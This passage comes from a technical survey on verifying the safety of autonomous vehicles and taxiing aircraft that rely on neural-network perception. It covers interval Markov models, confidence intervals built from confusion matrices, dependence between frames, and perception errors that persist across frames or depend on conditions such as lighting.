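               + [0.480,0.552]:(eh'=2)&(t'=3);
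```

For an interval Markov chain, `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` return the smallest and largest probabilities that the intervals allow. A query on an interval MDP specifies `min` or `max` twice, first for the choice of actions and then for the choice of probabilities. If the designer controls neither choice, `Pmaxmax=? [ F "error" ]` gives the worst-case probability of reaching an error state. PRISM supports probabilities of temporal-logic properties and expected rewards for reaching a target.

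Storm 1.9.0 (2024) introduced interval models and robust value iteration. Version 1.12.0 (March 2026) added interval Markov chains, and version 1.13.0 (May 2026) added properties with a step limit for both kinds of model. Step limits matter because many taxiing and braking analyses have a fixed horizon.

Storm's terms can mislead in a safety analysis. Storm's *Step Four*, a tutorial page, defines "robust" as resolving the uncertainty against the policy. That is the cautious setting when the query is for the maximum probability of *winning*. When the query is for the maximum probability of an *error*, however, the formal policy maximizes the chance of error, and "robust" uses the probabilities that make the error least likely. An engineer who wants an upper bound on failure should choose "cooperative" for that query, or ask for the minimum probability of staying safe in robust mode.

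#### Several uncertain components at once

When two PRISM modules with interval probabilities move together, PRISM multiplies their ranges. This is sound but can be loose. Suppose each of two networks errs with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, independently, and the system fails if exactly one errs. The true worst case is 0.32, when both rates are 0.2. Multiplication gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Range |
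|---|---|
| Both err | 0.01–0.04 |
| Only the first errs | 0.08–0.18 |
| Only the second errs | 0.08–0.18 |
| Neither errs | 0.64–0.81 |

A solver given only these ranges can set the probabilities of the first and last outcomes to their minimums, which leaves 0.35 for failure, even though no pair of error rates produces that combination.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) says that multiplied intervals are loose because they include such spurious distributions. It extends PRISM with two alternatives to multiplication. One enumerates the extreme combinations of the separate ranges and gives exact results. The other uses McCormick relaxations, which replace each product of two unknowns with linear inequalities so that a linear program can bound it. The benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance. For perception models with separate tables for position and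 heading, as in TaxiNet, such methods could recover some of the precision lost by multiplying intervals.

Other recent work concerns speed and the choice between equally safe controllers. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) present *IntervalMDP.jl*, a package for faster value iteration. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) studies a close relative of interval MDPs, in which each probability may deviate from a central value by a limited amount. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that PRISM's robust policies, though optimal in the worst case, can perform worse than necessary when the probabilities are more favourable. A second run of value iteration, restricted to policies that are optimal in the worst case, fixes this and less than doubles the running time.

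### FACT and the TaxiNet intervals

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for TaxiNet differently, using FACT, a tool that keeps every unknown probability as a symbol. FACT takes as input the model and the counts from the confusion matrix. It first derives an algebraic formula for the failure probability in terms of the symbols. It then computes simultaneous confidence intervals for the symbols and searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula within them. Because the same symbol appears wherever the model uses the same table entry, FACT avoids the extra conservatism of choosing a value separately for each occurrence.

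Computing intervals takes much longer than computing point estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% for three moves (`N=4`) but could not obtain them for more moves within two hours, whereas PRISM computed point estimates for 29 moves almost instantly. The intervals were narrower for the version with a run-time guard, although the guard leaves fewer images to estimate from.

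The intervals for the probability that the guarded system aborts, which is around one in a million, did not always widen as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimiser inside FACT can't handle such small numbers. They add that the results need not be wrong, since the intervals are meant to be conservative and some may be wider than necessary.

An interval model would handle longer runs with far less computation, since each round needs only sorting and addition. But its range also widens with every move, so a narrow range after three moves is weak evidence about the range after thirty.

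### Errors that never appeared in the test

The FACT results for `N=4` leave out every transition with a count of zero. Among the 398 images in which the airplane is far left, TaxiNet never placed it on the right, so the model treats this mistake as impossible. But zero errors in 398 images are compatible with a positive rate. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no errors satisfies

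$$(1-u)^{398} = 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/398} \approx 0.0075.$$

The shortcut $3/N$ gives almost the same number. This calculation assigns the entire 5% error probability to the upper limit, because the lower limit is zero. If the 95% confidence has to hold for all 34 entries at once, the upper limit rises to 0.016.

This mistake is dangerous. If the network places an airplane on the right when it is at the far left with a straight heading, the controller turns left and takes the airplane off the taxiway, unless the network also misjudges the heading as left. With the published probabilities, an airplane in this state leaves the taxiway on its next move with probability 0.008. An unseen error rate of 0.0075 would raise that to 0.013.

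Păsăreanu and colleagues knew about this problem and tested its effect. With the zero-count transitions included, FACT finished only for the heading property of the unguarded model, and only up to `N=3`. That took 140.7 seconds instead of 5.8. The resulting interval hardly differed, and they left the transitions out of the main analysis.

Their finding fits the arithmetic, but it depends on where the airplane starts and how far it goes. Within two moves, nearly all the heading risk comes from the right-hand side, where the dangerous mistakes have counts in the hundreds. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images. Even if the probability of that mistake were at its upper limit of 0.0014, it would add only about 0.0001 to a risk of 0.0098. An airplane that starts at the centre has a 0.003 probability of reaching the far left within two moves, so the missing entry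 for the far left barely affects three-move runs either. It would matter more for a segment that begins at the far left.

#### Why a lower limit of zero causes trouble

Cleaveland and colleagues require each range in their interval MDPs either to have a positive lower limit or to be exactly zero, because the solvers they rely on work only when it is known which transitions exist. This rules out the obvious remedy of giving the unseen transition the range $[0, 0.0075]$.

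A state's only exit may be an error transition that does not appear in the test data. The error never occurs if that transition has probability zero, but it is certain to occur eventually if the probability is positive, however small. Before they start iterating, solvers usually follow the model's transitions to find the states from which the target is certain or impossible, but an interval that includes zero leaves open whether the transition exists.

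In practice, users replace the zero lower limit with a small positive number. PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial keeps every lower limit at 0.0001 or above, and Storm's function for adding uncertainty to a model uses the same number as its default minimum. The range for the unseen mistake becomes $[0.0001, 0.0075]$, so the model no longer covers a network that never makes this mistake. If the mistake leads to failure, the worst case uses the upper limit and the change does no harm. If the mistake leads to a safe state, the 0.0001 minimum can make the failure probability too low, by at most 0.0001 per move for each such entry, or 0.003 over 30 moves. That is negligible for TaxiNet, whose failure probability over 29 moves is 0.47, but a system with a target of one failure in a million would need a far smaller minimum.

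A step limit removes the mathematical difficulty, because over a fixed number of steps the failure probability changes gradually as a transition probability approaches zero. TaxiNet's model has a counter that ends each run, so a lower bound of zero would be harmless there in principle, although a solver that requires positive lower bounds will still reject it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest proving that the network cannot make the mistake, which would justify leaving the transition out. Such a proof would have to cover every image the camera could take from the far left. Collecting more data is more realistic but slow. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of this error is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent images from that bin with no such error. Since the training and test data mostly show airplanes near the centre line, testers would have to place the airplane at the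 edge of the taxiway on purpose.

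## Continuous states and the variation inside each bin

More test images give a better estimate of a bin's average error rate, but the rate at one end of the bin can still be much worse than the average. To test their method for handling this, Cleaveland and colleagues used a synthetic detector whose chance of seeing an obstacle falls with the distance $d$, in metres, along a logistic curve:

$$q(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.1\,(d-35)}}.$$

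This detector sees an obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres, and its average over the bin between them is 0.5. If 1,000 evenly spread test images yield 500 detections, the 95% confidence interval is 0.47–0.53. With 10,000 images it shrinks to 0.49–0.51. Both intervals contain the average, but neither contains the detection rate at either end of the bin, and the narrower interval contains the detection rate over a smaller part of the bin.

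This matters because a car may pass through each bin at an unfavourable point. Suppose a car gets three frames, one in each of three 10-metre bins, and crashes if the detector misses the obstacle in all three. Treating the misses as independent gives:

| Detection rates used | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| Rates at 31, 21 and 11 m | 0.007 |
| Averages of the three bins | 0.017 |
| Rates at 39, 29 and 19 m | 0.036 |

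Badithela and colleagues use a separate confusion matrix for each distance band, which gives only the averages in the middle row. If a car takes its frames at the far end of each band, the computed risk is less than half the true risk.

### Enlarging the intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues widen each bin's interval in three steps:

1. Divide the state space into $n$ bins and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval $[\ell_i, u_i]$ for the detection rate in each bin $i$, with error level $\delta/n$.
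2. Fit one logistic curve to all the test data. Let $e_i$ be the difference between the curve's largest and smallest values in bin $i$.
3. Use $[\ell_i - e_i,\; u_i + e_i]$ as the bin's range in the interval MDP.

The justification is short. Let $q(x)$ be the true detection probability in state $x$ and $\bar q_i$ the average over the test images in bin $i$. An average lies between the smallest and largest values, so if $q$ varies by at most $e_i$ within the bin, no state can be further than $e_i$ from the average:

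$$\min_{x \in \text{bin } i} q(x) \;\ge\; \bar q_i - e_i \;\ge\; \ell_i - e_i, \qquad \max_{x \in \text{bin } i} q(x) \;\le\; \bar q_i + e_i \;\le\; u_i + e_i.$$

With five bins of 1,000 images each and 95% confidence for all five together, the first step gives a range of 0.459–0.541 for the 30–40 metre bin. The curve varies by 0.245 within that bin, so the range is widened by 0.245 on each side to 0.214–0.786. The true rates in the bin run from 0.378 to 0.622.

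The range is wider than necessary here because the images are evenly spread and the average is in the middle of the bin. If nearly all the images came from 30 metres, the average would be close to 0.62 and the range would need the full enlargement to reach the rate at 40 metres. The extra width means that the images in a bin need not have the same distribution as the positions the car will pass through.

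### The theorem and its assumption

The theorem says that the resulting model encloses the real system's probability of staying safe:

$$P_{\min} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{safe}) \;\le\; P_{\max},$$

where $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values that the interval MDP allows. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the collection of test data. It requires a conservative model of the controller and the dynamics, and it requires every $e_i$ to be at least as large as the true variation in its bin.

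The interval MDP includes the real car's behavior if each bin's range covers the detection probability at every state in the bin, and if that probability may change at each visit to the bin. The second condition is needed because a car that spends several frames in one bin is at a different distance in each frame.

The assumption about $e_i$ concerns only variation inside each bin. A fitted curve that is too high by 0.2 everywhere does not violate it, because the counts in each bin determine the level. This assumption is much weaker than trusting the curve for the detection rates themselves.

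The enlarged range can still miss the true rate, because a logistic curve either rises or falls throughout and is almost flat at its ends. Between 0 and 10 metres, the synthetic curve changes by only 0.047. Suppose a real detector has a rate of 0.95 over most of that stretch but drops to 0.5 in the last 2 metres, where the obstacle fills the image. The average is 0.86, and with 1,000 images and an equally flat fitted curve, the enlarged range extends down only to about 0.78. The model therefore excludes the rate in the last 2 metres, even though the statistics were done correctly. Plotting the data in narrower bins would reveal such a dip if enough images came from those distances.

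### Few wide bins or many narrow ones

Narrower bins reduce the variation inside each bin but leave fewer images to estimate each rate. They also increase the number of intervals that must all be correct. The table shows both effects for 5,000 independent images spread evenly over 50 metres, in a bin centred on 35 metres, where the synthetic curve is steepest:

| Bin width | Images per bin | Sampling margin | Enlargement | Final range |
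|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | ±0.164 | ±0.025 | 0.31–0.69 |
| 2 m | 200 | ±0.110 | ±0.050 | 0.34–0.66 |
| 5 m | 500 | ±0.064 | ±0.124 | 0.31–0.69 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | ±0.041 | ±0.245 | 0.21–0.79 |

With this much data, 2-metre bins give the tightest range. More images would reduce the sampling margins but not the enlargement, so the best width shrinks as the test set grows. Narrower bins also add states, which slows model checking.

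### Results for the synthetic detector and for YOLO11

In the synthetic study, the range computed by Cleaveland and colleagues contained the true safety probability at every bin size they tested. Without the enlargement, it did so only for small bins. They also multiplied the enlargement by factors of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and found that 0.7 was still enough, although the theorem covers only the full enlargement. This result fits the arithmetic above, in which about half the enlargement suffices for evenly spread images.

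The second study used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the perception model, Cleaveland and colleagues drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting from about 210 metres, and collected 181,000 frames. To estimate the crash probability, they let the braking system control the car in another 500 runs, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62–0.70 for the probability of crashing and 0.30–0.38 for the probability of staying safe.

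They then compared four ways of building the perception model from the same frames:

| Perception model | Did its result contain the true safety probability? |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals with enlargement | at every bin width |
| Confidence intervals without enlargement | only with small bins |
| Detection rates without intervals, as in Badithela and colleagues | never |
| Confidence intervals from the logistic curve alone | not with small bins |

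Counts without enlargement (second row) fail when bins are large, because they leave out the variation inside a bin, which grows with the bin. The logistic curve (fourth row) includes this variation but assumes that the real detection rate follows the curve. With small bins and this many frames, the range around the curve is probably so narrow that even a moderate misfit puts the true rate outside it.

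Containing the true value is a fairly weak test, since a range from 0 to 1 would always pass. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges are conservative and leave improving them to future work. The study also covers only one starting point, from which two in three runs crash. The 500 test runs from that point already give an interval 0.08 wide without any model. The model is useful for other starting points, other controllers, and systems that crash too rarely to measure directly, but the CARLA study does not test those uses.

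### Counting frames or counting runs

The Clopper-Pearson interval requires independent samples, but the 181,000 frames come from 500 runs, with about 362 frames per run taken roughly 0.6 metres apart. If a detector misses the Prius at 38 metres because of the light, it will probably miss it at 37.4 metres too.

A 5-metre bin contains about 4,310 frames, an average of between eight and nine from each of the 500 runs. If all the frames from one run always had the same result, the bin would carry no more information than 500 independent frames. The actual amount is between that of 500 and 4,310 independent frames. Keeping one randomly chosen frame per run in each bin avoids the need to estimate it. If the runs are independent, these 500 frames are too, however strongly the frames within a run depend on each other.

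The next table compares the sampling margins for a detection rate of 0.5, with 95% confidence for all distance bins together. The true curve for CARLA is unknown, so the enlargement comes from the steepest part of the synthetic curve.

| Bin width | Frames per bin | Margin, counting frames | Margin, counting runs | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 862 | ±0.063 | ±0.083 | ±0.025 |
| 5 m | 4,310 | ±0.025 | ±0.073 | ±0.124 |
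| 10 m | 8,619 | ±0.016 | ±0.069 | ±0.245 |

Counting runs instead of frames makes the sampling margin three times as wide for 5-metre bins. For 1-metre bins, the margin widens by only about a third, because each run contributes fewer than two frames to a bin.

This changes the choice of bin width. If every frame counts as a sample, narrower bins contain fewer samples each, but if the samples are runs, each bin has 500 regardless of width, until the bins become narrower than the distance between frames. The last two columns add up to a total margin of 0.108 for 1-metre bins and 0.314 for 10-metre bins, so narrow bins are clearly better when runs are the samples, as long as the model checker can handle that many.

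The correction has its largest relative effect where the detector is most reliable. If the detector never misses the Prius in a 5-metre bin close to the car, 4,310 independent frames would give an upper bound of 0.0017 on the miss rate, while 500 runs give a bound of only 0.015. A braking car often captures several frames in such a bin, and multiplying their miss rates magnifies the difference.

Counting runs would widen the intervals, so the enlarged model would still contain the true value at every bin width and the main CARLA result would hold. But the stated confidence level does not follow from the data as counted, and a model with the correct level would give looser bounds. Even then, all 500 runs approach the same red Prius, so they sample only encounters with that car.

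Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem of dependence between frames by treating each complete run as one sample. They divide the states of a simulated car on a hill into regions and record the largest perception error of each run in each region. A statistical bound on these maxima holds for all frames of a new run at once, even if its frames depend on each other. They face a similar trade-off, since they have to divide the permitted error probability among the regions.

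This approach suits a network that estimates a position or a speed. It would help less with a yes-or-no detector, because the largest error in a run would only show whether the detector missed the obstacle at least once. At middle distances, almost every run would include a miss.

### Training the model at one speed and using it at another

All the frames for the CARLA model came from a car travelling at 6 metres per second, but the tested car starts at 20. The theorem requires $e_i$ to cover every difference between states in the same bin, including differences in speed, because speed is part of the state. A curve fitted to distance alone, from data at one speed, cannot show how detection changes with speed.

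Perception error may well change with speed and braking. Waite and colleagues give motion blur at higher speeds as an example of error that depends on the state. Hard braking also tips a car forward, which moves the obstacle in the camera image, and this never happens in a run at constant speed. The successful test from 50 metres suggests that any such effect fit within the model's margins. The test can't show how much of the margin the effect used, or whether the effect would also fit within the margins of a less conservative model.

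Waite and colleagues require all data to come from the controller they want to verify, so that the test runs visit the same states as the real ones. This removes the mismatch, but a new controller needs new data. The equivalent for CARLA would be to collect frames while the braking system drives, or at several constant speeds.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, instead remove the dependence on the controller. Their four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, using a network that draws a box around each obstacle. For each of about 400 calibration rooms, they compute how much the boxes must grow to enclose all the obstacles from every viewpoint in a fixed set. They use these values to derive an enlargement that is sufficient in a new room with a chosen probability, whichever of these viewpoints the robot passes through.

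They compared this worst-case version with one that averages the errors over viewpoints. In 100 new simulated rooms, the averaged version missed obstacles more often than allowed at every error limit they tried, while the worst-case version stayed within each limit. The averaged version failed because the robot's path led it to viewpoints where the network was worse than average, which is much the same reason that a bin's average detection rate fails.

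### Removing choices from the model of the car

Bins also make the car's movement uncertain. A car that moves 2 metres per step may or may not leave a 10-metre bin, depending on where in the bin it starts. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard construction for an earlier version of the braking system. For each bin of distance and speed, it computes every bin the car could reach in one step and adds a nondeterministic choice among them. This is conservative but very pessimistic when the bins are wide. In the worst case, the modelled car can cross a bin boundary at every step and cover 50 metres in 5 steps, while the real car needs 25.

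The many choices also slow down the model checker. The paper reduces them by assuming monotonic safety, which for the braking car means that being farther from the obstacle, or driving more slowly, never makes a collision more likely. If the car could reach either of two bins at the same speed, the bin nearer the obstacle is the worst case, so the engineer can delete the transition to the farther one. This leaves the minimum safety probability unchanged if the assumption holds. Deleting these transitions made model checking about ten times faster for the braking car, and up to a hundred times faster for a system that keeps water tanks from overflowing or running dry.

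The assumption is sometimes false. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a car drives at 11 metres per second, can brake by 10 metres per second in each one-second step, and detects an obstacle at $d$ metres with probability $1 - d/20$ (for whole numbers of metres). It stops in time with probability 0.2955 from 14 metres and 0.315 from 13 metres. The car can't stop in time unless it detects the obstacle at its starting distance, which is more likely from 13 metres. This outweighs having less time for a second detection.

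To see how much such exceptions matter, Cleaveland and colleagues enumerated all 11,664 schedulers of a small braking model. The assumption held under every scheduler for 15 of the 17 pairs of states that the deletions relied on. For the other two, it held under 50% and 66% of schedulers. The reduced model gave a minimum safety probability of 0.990, but the true minimum was 0.986, so the model understated the risk of a collision as 1.0% instead of 1.4%.

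On the full braking system, the reduced models gave a lower safety probability than the simulator for a range of bin sizes. In the simulator, the car crashed in 20 of 300 runs from 160 metres. The pessimism of the bins apparently outweighed the exceptions there, but a result on one system doesn't prove that the models are conservative. According to the paper, the exceptions arise near distances and speeds where the braking power or the detection probability changes abruptly. A perception model with one detection rate per bin adds another such change at every bin boundary.

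The two braking studies also differ in what they assume about successive frames. The 2021 perception model uses the distance bin and the detector's last three outputs, because weather and similar car positions make consecutive detections depend on each other. In the 2025 theorem, the chance of a detection depends only on the car's current state.

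## Errors that persist from one frame to the next

A perception model that depends only on the current state draws a new error at every step. In the crosswalk model of Badithela and colleagues, the pedestrian stands still, but the network's label is drawn at random again each time the car moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues model the taxiing airplane in the same way. Real errors often have causes that last longer than one frame, such as a low sun or a dirty lens.

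### The same average, fifteen times the risk

In the three-frame braking example, the network misses the obstacle with probability 0.1 in each frame. Suppose 0.1 is an average over two kinds of drive. On 80% of drives the light is good and the miss rate is 0.02. On the other 20%, glare raises it to 0.42. A confusion matrix from a mixed test set still gives $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.42 = 0.1$. But the collision probability is now

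$$0.8 \times 0.02^3 + 0.2 \times 0.42^3 \approx 0.0148,$$

instead of 0.001. The reason is that one miss makes glare more likely, and glare makes the next miss more likely:

| | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.100 |
| Frame 2, after one miss | 0.356 |
| Frame 3, after two misses | 0.416 |

More test data does not correct the error. With 10,000 images, each from a different drive, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.094–0.106, and an interval MDP puts the collision probability between 0.0008 and 0.0012. The miss-rate interval is correct for the average over all drives. However, the solver can raise the miss rate after earlier misses only as far as 0.106, while the real rate rises to 0.416. A range of 0.02–0.42 would cover both kinds of drive, but the worst-case collision probability would then be 0.074, five times the true value.

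Testing on image sequences would expose the problem. In this example, two misses in a row occur on 3.6% of drives, compared with 1% if misses were independent. A confusion matrix can't show this difference because it discards the order of the images.

Persistence can reduce risk. The car that approaches the crosswalk at speed 10 stops correctly with probability 0.0895, because it needs ten suitable labels in a row and each is drawn independently. If the network instead kept its first label for the whole approach, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which has probability 0.67. Assuming independent errors can therefore overstate the risk when a single error is enough to cause a failure, although it understates the risk when a failure takes several errors in a row.

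### How long perception errors last

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) contrasts rain, which disturbs each measurement separately and so produces independent errors, with a reflective car body, which disturbs all of them and produces errors that are not independent. In its case study, a car uses the lidar detector PointPillars to brake for a stopped vehicle. A tracker keeps track of the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and braking must then lapse for five more frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames.

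The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames from uncrowded scenes. Salay and colleagues raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and, assuming independent misses, calculated a probability of $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ for 14 or more misses. They accept the assumption for typical cars but say that an unusual car, once missed, will probably be missed in every later frame too. If the detector always missed one car in 87,000, that alone would double the probability. The single-frame miss rate is compatible with this, but also with the other extreme, in which all the misses in the test come from cars that the detector never detects and the probability is about 0.05.

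The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the number of missed frames. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) fed artificial misses to the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator, where it followed another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. Gap length had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short. Short gaps did cause trouble in a second test, where a pedestrian crossed the road. The software kept treating the pedestrian as a new object, could not estimate a walking speed, and failed to brake.

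Measurements from real driving are weak evidence that errors persist from one frame to the next. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the driving dataset, defines a "longest gap duration" for each object, on the grounds that losing an object for several seconds is worse than many brief interruptions. *PolarMOT* (2022) lists this measure for six trackers, with averages from 0.66 to 1.38 seconds. However, the dataset has only two labelled frames per second. If each missed frame counts as half a second, a tracker that missed an object in 10% of frames, independently, would also have an average longest gap of about 0.66 seconds over a 20-second scene. The averages also include objects that a tracker never found, for which the whole track counts as a gap.

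Data from a robot among pedestrians give better evidence of long gaps. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) compares trackers on stretches where a lidar detector lost a person, including gaps of 1.5 seconds, or 15 misses in a row at ten frames per second. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed half of all people would produce such a run from a given starting frame only about three times in 100,000. A more plausible explanation is that people in a crowd block each other from view.

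Remembering earlier frames helped little in that study. After one second without detections, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases, and most trackers had lost nearly everyone. Tracking removes short gaps in detection but leaves the long ones. Assuming that errors are independent between frames underestimates the frequency of these long gaps the most.

### Adding memory to the model

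The most direct remedy is to make the cause part of the model's state. In PRISM, the braking example needs one more variable, which the controller cannot read:

```
// c: 0 not yet drawn, 1 clear, 2 glare
[] c=0 -> 0.8:(c'=1) + 0.2:(c'=2);
[] c=1 & k<=2 -> 0.98:(k'=4) + 0.02:(k'=k+1);
[] c=2 & k<=2 -> 0.58:(k'=4) + 0.42:(k'=k+1);
```

With matching commands for the third frame, PRISM returns 0.0148. If nobody knows how common glare is, the modeller can make the first command a nondeterministic choice, which gives a worst case of 0.074. But someone has to identify the cause and label the test data with it.

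A condition can also change during a run. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a continuous-time Markov chain to switch perception between modes, such as "detected" and "not detected", and include the mode in the closed-loop equations. They derive an inequality that, when satisfied, keeps the average squared tracking error bounded. For a single error variable that grows at rate $\gamma$ while detection fails, the inequality can hold only if detection failures last less than $1/(2\gamma)$ on average, however rare they are. This limit is one second when $\gamma = 0.5$ per second. The result guarantees stability on average and does not give a collision probability.

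Another remedy is to make the error rate depend on the network's previous outputs, which doesn't require naming a cause. The 2021 braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues used the last three outputs. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, learned such a model from Apollo's output on nuScenes. They divided the car's surroundings into zones, using sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of visibility in each zone. For each combination of zone and visibility, they modelled whether the car detects an object as a two-state Markov chain and estimated its probabilities by counting transitions between successive frames. Because many zones contain little data, they smoothed the estimates across neighbouring zones. They used the model in simulation, but a model checker would need only one extra Boolean variable per object.

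One step of memory captures much of the effect in the braking example, but less over longer runs:

| Perception model | 3 misses in a row | 10 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, rate 0.1 | 0.0010 | $1.0 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Rate depends on the previous output | 0.0127 | $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Hidden condition (the truth here) | 0.0148 | $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The two-state chain understates the probability of the longer run by a factor of almost four. After any miss, it uses 0.356 as the probability of another, even though each further miss makes glare more likely.

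### One perception model for each condition

Watson and colleagues build a separate perception model for each known environment condition. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The types of error also differ. When the airplane was centred with a straight heading, the network's estimate was correct in 964 bright images and "centre, left" in 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.

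Each matrix covers position and heading together, so the model no longer requires the two errors to be independent. Combining the matrix for condition $e$ with the controller and the dynamics gives a Markov chain with transition matrix $P_e$.

#### Summaries and how they multiply

A scenario is a condition $e$ that lasts for $H$ steps. Its summary consists of a matrix $A$ and a column $b$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = P_e^{H}.$$

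The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability that a system starting in $s$ is in $s'$ after $H$ steps without an error, and $b(s)$ is the probability of an error along the way. The bottom row keeps a failed system in the error state. If one scenario follows another, their joint summary is

$$(A_1, b_1)\,(A_2, b_2) = (A_1 A_2,\; b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

The system either fails in the first scenario, or survives it, arrives in some state, and fails from there in the second.

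Take an airplane with two safe states and these illustrative summaries:

| Scenario and start | Ends at centre | Ends at edge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, from centre | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bright, from edge | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dark, from centre | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dark, from edge | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An airplane that starts at the centre and taxis first in bright light, then in the dark, fails with probability

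$$0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.04 \times 0.30 = 0.117.$$

The same calculation for the other cases shows that the order matters, mainly for an airplane that starts at the edge:

| Order | From centre | From edge |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then dark | 0.117 | 0.175 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.121 | 0.323 |

Bright light gives an airplane at the edge a good chance of returning to the centre before dark.

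#### Forward and backward analysis

The exact start is often uncertain. If the row vector $x$ holds the probabilities of the possible starting states, the error probability is the weighted sum $x \cdot b$. Forward analysis finds its largest value over all starts that satisfy given linear constraints:

$$\max_x\; x \cdot b \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \cdot a_i \le \theta_i \text{ for each } i, \quad x \ge 0, \quad \sum_s x(s) = 1.$$

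This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the example, if at least 90% of airplanes start at the centre, the worst case puts the remaining 10% at the edge. This gives 0.123 for bright then dark and 0.141 for dark then bright.

Backward analysis starts from a permitted error probability $\epsilon$. The condition $x \cdot b \le \epsilon$ then describes all acceptable starting distributions $x$, with no further computation. If $\epsilon = 0.15$, up to 57% of airplanes may start at the edge when the bright scenario comes first, but only 14% when the dark one does.

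### Bounds for any order of scenarios

Nobody can list the order of light and shade in advance for every trip. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition $\varphi$ on the distribution over states that survives every scenario. They write $\{\varphi\}\,C\,\{\varphi\}\{\epsilon\}$ if, from any start satisfying $\varphi$, the scenario with summary $C$ causes an error with probability at most $\epsilon$ and leaves the surviving systems in a distribution that satisfies $\varphi$ again. Their acceleration rule is

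$$\frac{\{\varphi\}\,C_1\,\{\varphi\}\{\epsilon\} \quad \cdots \quad \{\varphi\}\,C_m\,\{\varphi\}\{\epsilon\}}{\{\varphi\}\,(C_1 | \cdots | C_m)^k\,\{\varphi\}\{1-(1-\epsilon)^k\}}$$

where the vertical bars mean that any of the $m$ scenarios may come next, $k$ times in total. The proof takes one scenario at a time. Whichever comes next, at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the remaining systems survive it, and the survivors satisfy $\varphi$ and are ready for the next one.

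To find $\varphi$, Watson and colleagues pick a value of $\epsilon$ and let $\varphi$ be the condition that no scenario causes an error with probability above $\epsilon$. A solver checks whether $\varphi$ still holds after each scenario. If it does not, they try a larger $\epsilon$.

In the two-state example, $\epsilon = 0.15$ allows at most 25% of airplanes at the edge. After a dark scenario, up to 38% of the survivors are at the edge, so the check fails. With $\epsilon = 0.184$ the limit is 42%, and the share at the edge after either scenario stays below it. The error probability over $k$ scenarios in any order is then at most $1 - 0.816^k$, or 0.33 for two scenarios and 0.64 for five. Without any condition on the start, $\epsilon$ would have to be 0.30, and the bounds would be 0.51 and 0.83. (The paper's own two-state example gives a bound of 0.15 that should be 0.17.)

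The rule is sound but can be loose, because it applies the worst scenario's error rate to every scenario. The sequence "bright then dark", starting from the centre, has an error probability of 0.117, about a third of the bound for two scenarios.

### Results for the taxiing airplane

Each TaxiNet scenario lasts 20 steps, and Watson and colleagues analysed pairs of them. They also included a "pooled" condition, which draws the lighting afresh at every step in proportion to the images in the dataset. These are the worst-case error probabilities for two kinds of start, each of which has to hold for at least 90% of airplanes:

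| Scenarios | Centred and straight | Far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

Most of the 0.030 failure probability comes from the 10% of airplanes that may start anywhere. An airplane that starts centred and straight fails within 40 bright steps with probability 0.009, while one that starts at the far right and points right fails with probability 0.221. In the dark, the centred airplane fails with probability of about 0.3 within only 20 steps. In the backward analysis, seven of the 15 starting states keep the error probability below 0.05 over 40 bright steps, but none does over 20 dark steps.

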